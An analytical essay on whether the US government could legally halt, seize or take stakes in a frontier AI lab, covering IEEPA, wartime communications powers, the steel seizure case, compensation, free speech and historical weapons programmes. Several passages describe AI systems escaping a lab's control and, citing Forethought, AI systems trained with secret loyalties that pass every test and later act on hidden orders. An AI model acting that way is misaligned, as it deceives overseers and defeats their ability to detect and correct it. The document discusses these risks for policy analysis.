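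Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president can declare an emergency only over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and he can use his powers only against the threat he has declared. Chinese spies stealing model weights or foreign hackers misusing a model would easily qualify, but a San Francisco lab losing control of its own system or a supplier refusing the Pentagon's terms would not. A government lawyer could argue that foreign competition drives the lab to take risks, but that reasoning could turn almost any American industry into a foreign threat. Even a strained declaration might survive, since the government maintains that courts cannot review emergency declarations.

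#### Whose property is it?

Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the president can block property only if a foreign country or national has some interest in it. If a Gulf sovereign wealth fund owned 4 percent of a lab incorporated in Delaware, and half the lab's paying users lived abroad, the president could freeze the fund's shares. He could probably also forbid the lab to sell subscriptions abroad, because a foreigner is a party to each sale. Blocking the model weights would be harder because, in ordinary company law, shareholders own shares in the company and not its assets, so the weights belong to an American corporation alone.

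The government would answer that IEEPA covers property in which foreigners have "any interest". In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois. Although an American corporation held title to the money, the court thought it enough that foreigners stood to benefit from it. That precedent would help an administration that wants to freeze a lab, but a lab does not hold its weights for its foreign users the way a charity holds money for the people it helps. The wealth fund, with its 4 percent stake, has a better claim to benefit from the weights. If a stake that small is enough, however, IEEPA covers nearly every large American company.

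IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is much easier to meet when a lab tries to move abroad, because a foreign buyer or new foreign parent company would have an obvious interest in whatever the lab was transferring to it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could use IEEPA to block such a move and export controls to keep the chips in the US. IEEPA is therefore better suited to keeping a lab in the country than to taking one over.

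#### Freezing and confiscating

When the president blocks property under IEEPA, the owner keeps title but cannot use, sell or move it without a licence. A complete freeze would still stop a lab within days, because the lab could not pay its staff or its cloud bill. Anyone who complies in good faith is immune from lawsuits, so the cloud company would have little reason to delay. Such a freeze would be a much harsher halt than the one in June, which left Anthropic's older models on sale.

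Congress did not add a power to take ownership of property until 2001, after the September 11 attacks. According to the U.S. Code, the president can use it only while the country is fighting an armed conflict or after a foreign state or foreign nationals have attacked it. He can confiscate the property of any foreign person, organisation or country that he finds took part in or helped with the hostilities or attack. President Bush used this power in March 2003 to take the Iraqi government's frozen funds in the United States. An American lab is not a foreign person, so the president could not use this power to confiscate it, even during a war. At most he could take the shares of a foreign investor that had helped an attacker.

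The president can also "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which foreigners have an interest, a power that goes further than a freeze but stops short of confiscation. A government lawyer might cite those words to make a lab move its weights to a guarded site. But if they already let the president take over property, Congress would not have needed to add a confiscation power in 2001 and attach so many conditions to it.

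#### The exemption for information

The president cannot use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information or "informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples are old (phonograph records, microfiche, CD-ROMs), but an answer from Claude to a reader in Brazil seems to qualify. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

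The Treasury has interpreted the exemption narrowly, as covering only material that was fully created and in existence at the time of the transaction. A film passes that test, but a model's answer does not, because the model writes it only after the customer asks. A court might not accept this distinction, since Congress widened the exemption in 1994, partly in response to the Treasury's approach.

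Under the Treasury's own test, weights have a stronger claim to the exemption than a model's answers because they exist before anyone pays for access. Congress excluded some exports from the exemption, including those that older export law controlled to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. But that exclusion cites two sections that Congress repealed in 2018, and it is unclear whether the newer export law replaces them. A lab defending its right to send weights abroad could therefore have to argue over how to interpret the outdated reference.

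### What the tariff ruling changes

Trump had claimed that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. Six justices rejected this claim on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Only three of them, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

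The Supreme Court's ruling on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would give little help to a lab that the president had only cut off from its foreign customers. The Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of the law, citing a 2001 order against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as an example. It also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

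A lab facing a takeover could cite the Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The majority thought it strong evidence against the tariffs that no earlier president had found such a power in the law. No president is known to have used IEEPA to run an American company either. The government had also argued that the law must allow tariffs because they are milder than a complete ban on imports. The justices replied that a tariff is a different kind of act because it raises money. A lab's lawyers could similarly argue that a power to forbid the lab's dealings with foreigners does not include a power to manage the lab.

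This argument may not win. The justices were especially protective of taxation, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and Roberts did not settle how far his reasoning extends to other powers that involve foreign affairs. The three dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, were more willing to read emergency statutes broadly. A president who defended an AI order on security grounds would probably have their sympathy and need two more votes.

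The president might also gain from delay. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled. That ruling came about a year after Trump announced the first of the tariffs. A frontier lab whose assets were frozen for a year would probably no longer be at the frontier, even if it won in court.

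### Closing the wires

Officials who find IEEPA too narrow can look to older powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* surveys federal powers that might apply, deliberately including unlikely ones, and warns that some uses would probably face serious legal challenges. The president's wartime power over communications would be one of the harder powers to apply to a lab.

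Under section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the president can close radio stations or let a government department use them in any proclaimed national emergency. He can do the same to facilities for "wire communication" only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Congress created the radio power in 1934. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended the wire power eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Congress enacted it in January 1942.

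The section does not mention computers. To apply it to a data centre, the government would rely on the same law's definition of wire communication, which includes facilities and services "incidental" to sending messages. A question to Claude travels by cable to a data centre and the answer travels back, so the building is arguably such a facility. But by that reasoning, any bank or hospital with a server room would also be a communications facility. The president's power to suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for these facilities suggests that Congress was thinking of the telephone and telegraph companies the Commission regulates. After the tariff ruling, a court is unlikely to read that definition as giving the president power over the whole computing industry.

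The president's emergency power over radio works no better. Computer chips emit electromagnetic radiation, but besides radio stations, the president can close only devices suitable as navigational aids from more than five miles away.

The president has a much stronger legal claim to the cables. In a war, or under a proclaimed threat of one, he could close the lines running into a data centre, and customers would lose access to the model that day. Thieves would also find it harder to copy the weights over the network. But the lab could continue training inside the building, so closing the lines would do much less to reduce the danger of losing control of a system during automated research.

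The executive branch has claimed wide powers over communications before. The Department of Justice's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* concluded that the president could control outgoing messages in an emergency, even though the Commission was barred from censorship and the Supreme Court had ruled against intercepting messages. Under a standing executive order, the director of the White House science and technology office exercises most of the section 606 powers once the president makes the necessary proclamation.

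### The steel seizure

Truman did not rely on a statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April, while American troops were fighting in Korea. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to manage the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ruled for them, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the government held the mills until 2 June.

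In the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), six justices ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Black wrote that commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to take private property to prevent a strike, because that was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

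The government had also argued that courts didn't need to stop the seizure because the companies could sue for money afterwards. Black rejected this argument because he doubted that owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, and because the damage to a working business would be very hard to measure. A lab could make this case at least as well as a steelmaker, since it might lose researchers every week that the government held it.

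Two statutes allowed seizures in 1952, and the government admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either. One was a part of the Defense Production Act, which the government's lawyers called too cumbersome and slow for the crisis and which Congress let lapse in 1953. The other was the Selective Service Act, whose seizure clause is still in force. It lets the president order a company to produce articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. If the company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant, and the government must pay fair compensation.

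#### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson (1952) began by saying he had learned as a president's legal adviser that broad and undefined powers have both practical advantages and grave dangers.

Jackson then ranked presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* summarises the scheme. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation has the most authority. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where he and Congress may both have authority. If he defies Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb".

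Congress has passed no law about seizing AI labs, so the classification depends on what the president wants to do and which law he cites. If Hegseth had used the Selective Service clause in February, he would have ordered an unrestricted Claude for the armed forces on Trump's authority and, when Anthropic refused, taken possession of its facilities. If the clause applied, the president would have been acting with Congress's authorisation. Anthropic would have argued that it did not apply, because a model is not an "article" and a rented data centre is not the company's plant. The clause seems to be the government's best existing route to a seizure, but it covers only seizures meant to obtain something, not those meant to stop production that the government considers dangerous.

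A president might send officials to shut down a system that a lab has lost control of and refuses to shut down itself. No act of Congress deals with this situation, so he could claim to be in the zone of twilight, where past practice would matter. In *Youngstown*, Justice Felix Frankfurter reviewed earlier seizures and found only three comparable ones, all between June and December 1941, which in his view were too few to establish a power. Truman had also reported his seizure to Congress twice, and Congress had done nothing, but its silence did not help his case. Still, a court would probably be more patient with a president who held a lab for two days to shut down a system than with one who held it for a year.

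If the president took over a normally working lab in peacetime against its owners' wishes, the legal dispute would look most like the steel case. In 1947, before that seizure, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures to settle strikes. Congress has not rejected the seizure of AI labs so directly, but it has let the Defense Production Act's seizure power lapse, restricted confiscation under IEEPA to hostile foreigners, and allowed control of wire facilities only in war or the threat of it. A court could infer that Congress did not want the president seizing American companies on his own judgement. The government would reply, correctly, that letting a law lapse is different from forbidding something. But the president would still need some law or constitutional provision that grants the power, and it is hard to see which one would.

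#### When the owners agree

The owners' consent can matter more than any of these legal limits. The government's main precedent in *Youngstown* was Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation aircraft factory in June 1941. Justice Jackson, who had been attorney general at the time, rejected the comparison and added that he would not bind a court by his "earlier partisan advocacy". North American had contracts with the government, and the plant held government-owned machinery. The company's owners also came close to consenting when they admitted that the situation was beyond their control.

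A lab whose AI system had escaped might well ask the government to send officials or soldiers, and then there would probably be no lawsuit. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's 1952 steel seizure with the Trump administration's recent equity stakes, which companies accepted. Agreement means less when a company fears that refusing would lead to exclusion from government business or an export order.

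In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), an anonymous former employee of a frontier lab, doubts that legal texts matter so much. He or she argues that when the stakes are high enough, a government will rewrite the law or take the technology by eminent domain, the power to buy property compulsorily. This fits Congress, which gave Roosevelt his power over wire communications seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. It is less convincing for a president acting alone, since Truman gave back the steel mills even though he could point to a war and a national strike.

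### Seizures with a law behind them

President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, under a 1916 army funding law that authorised him to take control of transport in wartime. In March 1918 Congress gave each railroad a yearly payment as compensation, based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government returned the lines to the companies in March 1920.

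That formula suited railroads because their past earnings were a reasonable guide to what they had lost. It would work poorly for a frontier lab, because investors value labs mostly for their expected future profits. If Congress ever authorised custody of a lab, it would have to set compensation another way or leave that to the courts.

During the Second World War Roosevelt seized dozens of businesses, and from June 1943 he could rely on the War Labor Disputes Act. One was Montgomery Ward, a department-store and mail-order company whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the War Labor Board. In April 1944 two soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office, and that December the government seized more of the company's property. The company's lawyers argued that the Act covered only plants that produced goods, and that a retailer did not produce any. A district judge agreed, an appeals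 court reversed him by two votes to one, and the government returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide.

An AI lab would raise the same sort of argument, since it, like a mail-order company, is not a factory. But the appeals court stretched the word "production" while the country was at war. An argument based on the literal words of a seizure law might therefore do well in peacetime but badly in the sort of emergency that would lead a government to seize a lab.

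Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made the government the sole owner of the materials that fuel nuclear weapons and of nearly all the plants that could make them. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret automatically, even if a private researcher had worked it out alone. People who want a state project for AI often have a similar law in mind. But the government had paid for the wartime bomb programme and already owned most of what the Act reserved to it, whereas private investors financed the AI labs. The president's authority would be strongest under an equivalent law for AI, but the law would also cost the government an enormous amount of money.

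In 1954 Congress relaxed the federal monopoly on atomic energy and let private companies own reactors under licence. A similar division would be harder for AI, because one set of weights can do both dangerous and ordinary work.

### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Justice William O. Douglas applied this rule to the steel mills in a separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a permanent taking would have amounted to nationalization, but that the government had to pay even if it kept the mills for only a week. He concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

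A halt differs from a seizure because the government takes nothing for itself. In the closest precedent, the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close in 1942 so that their miners would go to mines producing metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had never occupied or used the mines. In 2002 the court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation either. In such cases judges consider how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action.

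Anthropic would therefore have had little chance of compensation for its 18 days. A lab permanently banned from training would have a better case, but the government would argue that the ban was foreseeable because industry leaders had asked for a power to block training.

Copying the weights is harder to classify. The lab would still have its file, but much of the file's value comes from nobody else having it. In 1984 the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property and that the government can take them by disclosing them. The lab might lose little if officials kept their copy secret, but it could lose most of the file's value if they gave the copy to a competing contractor.

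If the government took over a company outright, it would normally owe the company's market value on the day it took it. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion in February 2026, and by June it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $900 billion. Waiting those four months would have raised the price of a takeover by at least $520 billion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. Anthropic's June valuation was about 2,250 times the $400 million the Pentagon paid for its stake in MP Materials.

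Custody would cost less, because the government would owe something closer to rent. Suppose a court treated 10 percent of the company's value as a fair yearly return. For a company worth $900 billion, the government would owe

$900 billion × 0.10 × (18 / 365) ≈ $4.4 billion

for 18 days, and $90 billion for a year. The June halt lasted the same 18 days, and the government is not known to have paid anything for it. A president who only wants a model offline has a strong financial reason to order the company to stop and leave the company where it is.

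The market price would also overstate the value of what the government got. Investors price a lab on the assumption that its researchers will stay, but the researchers could resign the day after a seizure. Officials also couldn't easily lower the price by threatening the company first, because courts generally disregard a fall in price caused by the government's own plan. Schneier and Sanders avoid most of this problem by having the government wait until investors have given up on the labs. Ackerman proposes paying the owners nothing, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits as long as the companies are worth something.

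### Orders about code and answers

Even with a statute and full payment, the government would still face limits under the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is speech, in a case about a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs online. If model weights are speech too, an order not to release them would ban publication in advance, which courts permit very rarely. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. Users could also object, because the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information.

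The government can respond to a free-speech challenge by arguing that it wants to control what the model does, regardless of what anyone is saying. Weights also differ from source code, which programmers read and learn from, because nobody reads hundreds of billions of weights. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online because of what the program did when run. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage that they were.

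The reply is convincing for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but weaker for one that only explains things, as a book does. The closest case arose under the atomic energy laws. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The judge was willing to block publication because the possible harm was so great, but his order became useless once the information was out. An order against releasing a model's weights would also be useless once the weights had been published.

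Courts also give weight to security judgements that Congress has made. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Trump's attempt to ban the same app under IEEPA in 2020 had failed in the lower courts. The two cases differed in many ways, but in 2025 the government had a statute written for the purpose and a long congressional record to support it.

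Much would depend on the wording of the order. The government could fairly easily defend a ban on training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, because the ban applies regardless of the model's output. An order about which questions a model may answer regulates content directly and would be very hard to defend if the forbidden answers were political. Officials' motives also matter. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and a lab fighting a seizure would search officials' posts about it for evidence of the same motive.

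## Whether a government in control would stop the work

If Congress authorised and paid for a seizure, the legal limits would no longer matter. Whether officials would then stop the work, or do it more carefully than the company had, would depend on what the seizure gave them and what they wanted to do with it. People who want the state to take over a frontier lab usually assume that officials would do one or the other.

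### What a seizure delivers

Officials could take the data centres, the weights, the training data and the code, but not what the researchers know. jhallard, the former lab employee, thinks this knowledge matters most, because no lab has a reliable method for making a better model. Researchers choose many of the settings for a training run on instinct, and they sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked. Unlike a steel mill, which can go on making the same steel under new managers, a lab falls behind within months if it doesn't improve its models.

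The researchers can also leave. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many of the most valuable researchers are already rich, so a government could not keep them with money alone. jhallard imagines a dispute in which the government forces a lab to retrain its model. Nobody resigns at first, but the retraining takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month and investors become alarmed. The government has to guarantee the lab's debts in return for seats on the board, and ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

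That story is invented, but something similar has happened. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Meta's experience suggests that keeping most of the staff might not be enough either. As jhallard notes, Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not rejoined the leading labs by early 2026. Much of the know-how apparently belongs to teams that are used to working together.

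The argument that staff would leave after a takeover is weaker in an emergency. Scientists have worked willingly for governments when they believed in the purpose, as most did at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. More staff would probably stay after a takeover prompted by an attack or a disastrous accident than after one prompted by a contract dispute.

### Running a lab and stopping one

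A government that wants better models needs the researchers to stay and try hard, but it can stop development without their help. It can cut the lab's electricity, order cloud companies to refuse its work and block customers' access. In June, one letter from the Commerce Department took two models offline within five hours. jhallard similarly argues that regulation can easily slow a company that resists the government but does little to make a favoured company more capable.

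Some invented probabilities make the difference clearer. Suppose a seized lab cannot stay at the frontier without ten particular specialists, and each has a 90 percent chance of staying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten stay is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If stopping the lab requires only that two cloud companies obey an order, and each is 98 percent likely to obey, the chance of success is about 96 percent (0.98²). But if copies of the weights exist in ten places, and officials have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Stopping a lab is easier than running one only while a few people control whatever the government has to stop.

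Copies of a model's weights are a much bigger obstacle to halting its use than to halting the training of new models. The weights may be in backups, with a cloud company that serves the model to customers, or with a thief. Running a copy takes a small fraction of the chips needed to train a new frontier model, so somebody could do it unnoticed. Training a successor takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. If officials fear that a model will help someone make a pathogen, seizing the lab's copy achieves little once another is outside their control. They can still prevent the next model from being trained by controlling the large data centres.

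Staff can undermine either kind of halt by joining rivals. OpenAI's employees could make their threat to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs and computers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which reached the frontier. If a government closed one American lab, the others would gain its best people, and some of its foreign researchers would go abroad. The work would continue elsewhere after a delay. To stop it, the government would have to apply the halt to every American lab, and foreign labs would have to be far enough behind for the halt to matter. jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026.

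Staff may also lose their power to obstruct a takeover. Every lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard imagines one that depends on 15 executives instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers. Such a lab would resemble the defence contractors that the government has managed for decades. A government could wait until then and take over a lab that still worked. It would also face fewer employees who might refuse to do dangerous work.

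### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization, in which the lab stays mainly private, would spare the government much of this trouble. The usual reason for expecting it is that narrower measures can answer most security worries at a much lower price than ownership. If officials fear theft, they can require security clearances and guards. If they fear losing a supplier, they can write long contracts or ask for a seat on the board. They add controls after each incident, and no single step looks like a takeover. (At the mild end, where a lab only has to file reports, this is ordinary regulation, and calling it nationalization stretches the word.)

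Only some of these measures would let the government stop a lab. A resident inspector can report a dangerous training run but cannot end it without a further legal power. A licence requirement for large training runs, a cap on computing power or a government-controlled shut-off switch would let officials block or halt a run while the company stayed entirely private. Owning shares in a company would give the government much less power to stop it than people tend to assume.

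#### The stakes in Intel and OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of almost 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the government received no board seats and gives the price as $11.1 billion. Other reports give $8.9 billion because they leave out $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The deal had some connection to security, since over a third of the $8.9 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. But the stake does not let the government halt anything Intel does.

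The talks with AI companies that became public in June 2026 had a different purpose. Trump spoke of making Americans partners in a technological revolution, and Altman wanted the public to share in the profits. Nobody involved is reported to have offered security as the main reason. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that by July OpenAI was suggesting that each leading AI company put 5 percent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic was not part of the talks. By October Trump was saying only that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A 5 percent stake would not give the government the power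 to halt a company's work.

#### Sanders's stock tax

Bernie Sanders's bill comes closer to a power to halt. It would use a one-time tax to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His reasons are jobs, privacy, mental health and the power of a few rich men. The American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, quotes goals from its text that include public safety, worker welfare and fair competition, but the case for the bill does not rest on national security.

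Half the votes are enough to defeat a proposal but not to pass one. Senator Sanders's op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by his office, also calls for the public to have equal representation on each company's board. If a company's rules required the board to approve each large training run, the public's directors could block a run. If managers could start a run without board approval, those directors would need at least one more vote to end it. The fund's share would also shrink as the companies raised money. If a company issued new shares equal to 10 percent of its existing ones and the fund bought none, the fund's share would fall from 50 percent to 50 / 1.1 ≈ 45.5 percent. Congress could fix both problems by giving the commission an explicit veto over training, but that veto would work just as well without the shares.

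#### An owner's interest in growth

The shares might even make a halt less likely. Kalash warns that part ownership could make a government reluctant to investigate an AI company or hold it liable for harm. The sums in Sanders's plan would be large enough for voters to notice. His office values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests an annual payment of 5 percent, which comes to a little over $1,000 for each American. If a president halted training and the companies lost 10 percent of their value as a result, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's payment would fall to a little over $900.

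Kalash would separate the roles by putting any stake in a fund outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its voting rights capped or suspended. That would protect companies from political interference and regulators from pressure by their own colleagues. It would also give the public a financial interest in growth without the votes to slow it. A passive stake may be a fair way to share profits, but it would not help the government stop a lab.

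A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, gives far more control for its size. Lichtenberg cites the Cato Institute's estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes of various kinds, including golden shares, in roughly 20 companies. The government demanded the one in U.S. Steel on national security grounds in 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It lets the president block the closure of certain plants. That September, in one of the few cases where the government has used such a veto, the administration reportedly used it to keep production going at a mill in Illinois, making the company drop a plan to wind down work there.

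### What governments have done with their own programmes

The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after the surrender. The danger that had justified the project was gone by then, though the government was still fighting Japan and so had a use for the weapon.

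The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case, because the government's own experts advised against it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, an advisory committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful weapon, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody had a workable design. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, also opposed the programme by three votes to two. President Truman went ahead in January 1950, after asking his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the weapon was among the charges against him.

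President Nixon, by contrast, ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and ordered the stockpile destroyed. The programme had run since 1943, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep at least part of it. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, that poorer countries could copy them cheaply, and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Defensive research continued, and a Senate inquiry found in 1975 that a CIA official had kept a small supply of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

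In October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Officials exempted some projects from the pause, and in December 2017 they replaced it with case-by-case review. The pause covered only federal money, and the government asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily.

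Government control does not explain the difference, since the government owned or paid for all four programmes. Control made the halts of 1969 and 2014 easy, because officials only had to stop spending, but it did not determine whether officials wanted one. Truman thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. Nixon could accept a similar gap in biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. He also stood to gain from restraint, since an American programme would have taught other countries how to make a cheap weapon. In 2014 the experiments had scientific and medical aims, and no rival seemed likely to win a war by doing them first.

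Four programmes are too few to establish a rule, and other cases might suggest a different one. But the comparison creates a problem for anyone who wants the state to seize a lab in order to stop it. The argument for seizure starts by comparing frontier AI to a strategic weapon, and the more decisive officials believe that weapon to be, the more their position resembles Truman's. Trump already talks this way. CoinGape quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected calls to slow down, some of which came from the heads of the labs. If his administration had owned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the people in charge would have been less inclined to slow down than the companies' actual leaders were.

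A government might treat some capabilities differently from others. A model that helps people make pathogens resembles the biological weapons programme Nixon ended, because it is easy to copy and the United States is better off if nobody has it. Officials would have good reason to remove that ability or restrict access to it. A model that can break into a rival's networks or speed up AI research resembles the hydrogen bomb, and officials would probably keep developing it in secret. State control would therefore reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders more than the risk of losing control of a system. An accident with an AI system could change officials' approach, since the 2014 pause followed accidents that frightened them.

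### Whether the state would be more careful

A state lab could also continue the work more safely, but the US defence department's record with nuclear reactors is mixed. The navy has run hundreds of reactors since the 1950s without a known meltdown, largely because of strict training and an engineering office that can overrule commanders. The army's much smaller reactor programme had an explosion in Idaho in 1961 that killed three men.

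The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By the early 1970s, critics in Congress and elsewhere thought that promotion was interfering with regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the agency in two. A government that owned an AI lab would have a more severe version of the same conflict, because it would be the developer, the main military customer and the safety inspector. Companies have a conflict of interest too, but an outside regulator can at least fine them or shut them down.

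### One project or several

If the government took over all the leading labs, it would probably merge at least some of their work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper's best guess is that a merger would "probably" do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. Its main reason is that a single project would hold far more power than any one lab does now.

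Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how that power might lead to a coup. Today, anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, and they can refuse. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could obey one person. Someone who controlled their training could also make them secretly loyal, so that they passed every test and later acted on hidden orders. Each generation of systems could then build the same loyalty into the next. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to control the whole army.

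Having several competing labs offers some protection against hidden loyalties in AI systems. Each lab's experts can examine the others' systems, and a government can buy from two suppliers and use one system to monitor the other. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would know enough to detect a hidden loyalty, and internal audits might rely on AI systems with the same loyalty. The armed forces would also get all their AI from one source, so a single flaw would affect all of it. And without competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to give anyone else its best models.

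#### Accountability

Defenders of public ownership reply that voters can remove a president but have no say over the head of a company. That danger is real, and Forethought thinks executives at AI labs are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems, since they direct the training. But voters can only judge what they know about. Truman was vice president for nearly three months, yet he learned what the Manhattan Project was only after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president. Most members of Congress had voted to fund it without knowing its purpose.

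A public project would be accountable only if people other than the president could inspect it and block its decisions. Forethought recommends oversight by courts and legislative committees, ideally with allied governments involved, and rules that keep any one official from acting alone. Sanders's commission attempts this by having the president choose from a list of names picked by Congress. But a project with overwhelming power might ignore all such rules. A competitor is harder to ignore because it has its own models and a commercial reason to use them.

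#### Security

Another reply is that one project would be easier to guard, because it would have fewer systems to protect, more money for security and the government's best defences. Forethought accepts these advantages but points out that a single national project would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and employees to watch than several smaller labs combined. A merger would also do more to keep model weights away from terrorists than from China, because China has the means to respond to better defences by trying harder and terrorist groups usually do not. The government could also impose the same defences on several private companies, though that would cost more and might work less well.

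#### Fewer competitors

The strongest reply for someone worried about losing control of AI is that a merger would end the race between American labs. Each extra lab makes it more likely that someone will build a system nobody can control, and racing tempts labs to skimp on testing. Merging the labs would also pool their chips, which could lengthen the American lead. If the lead over China grew from seven months to twelve, for example, the project could stop for five months at the most dangerous point and still be seven months ahead.

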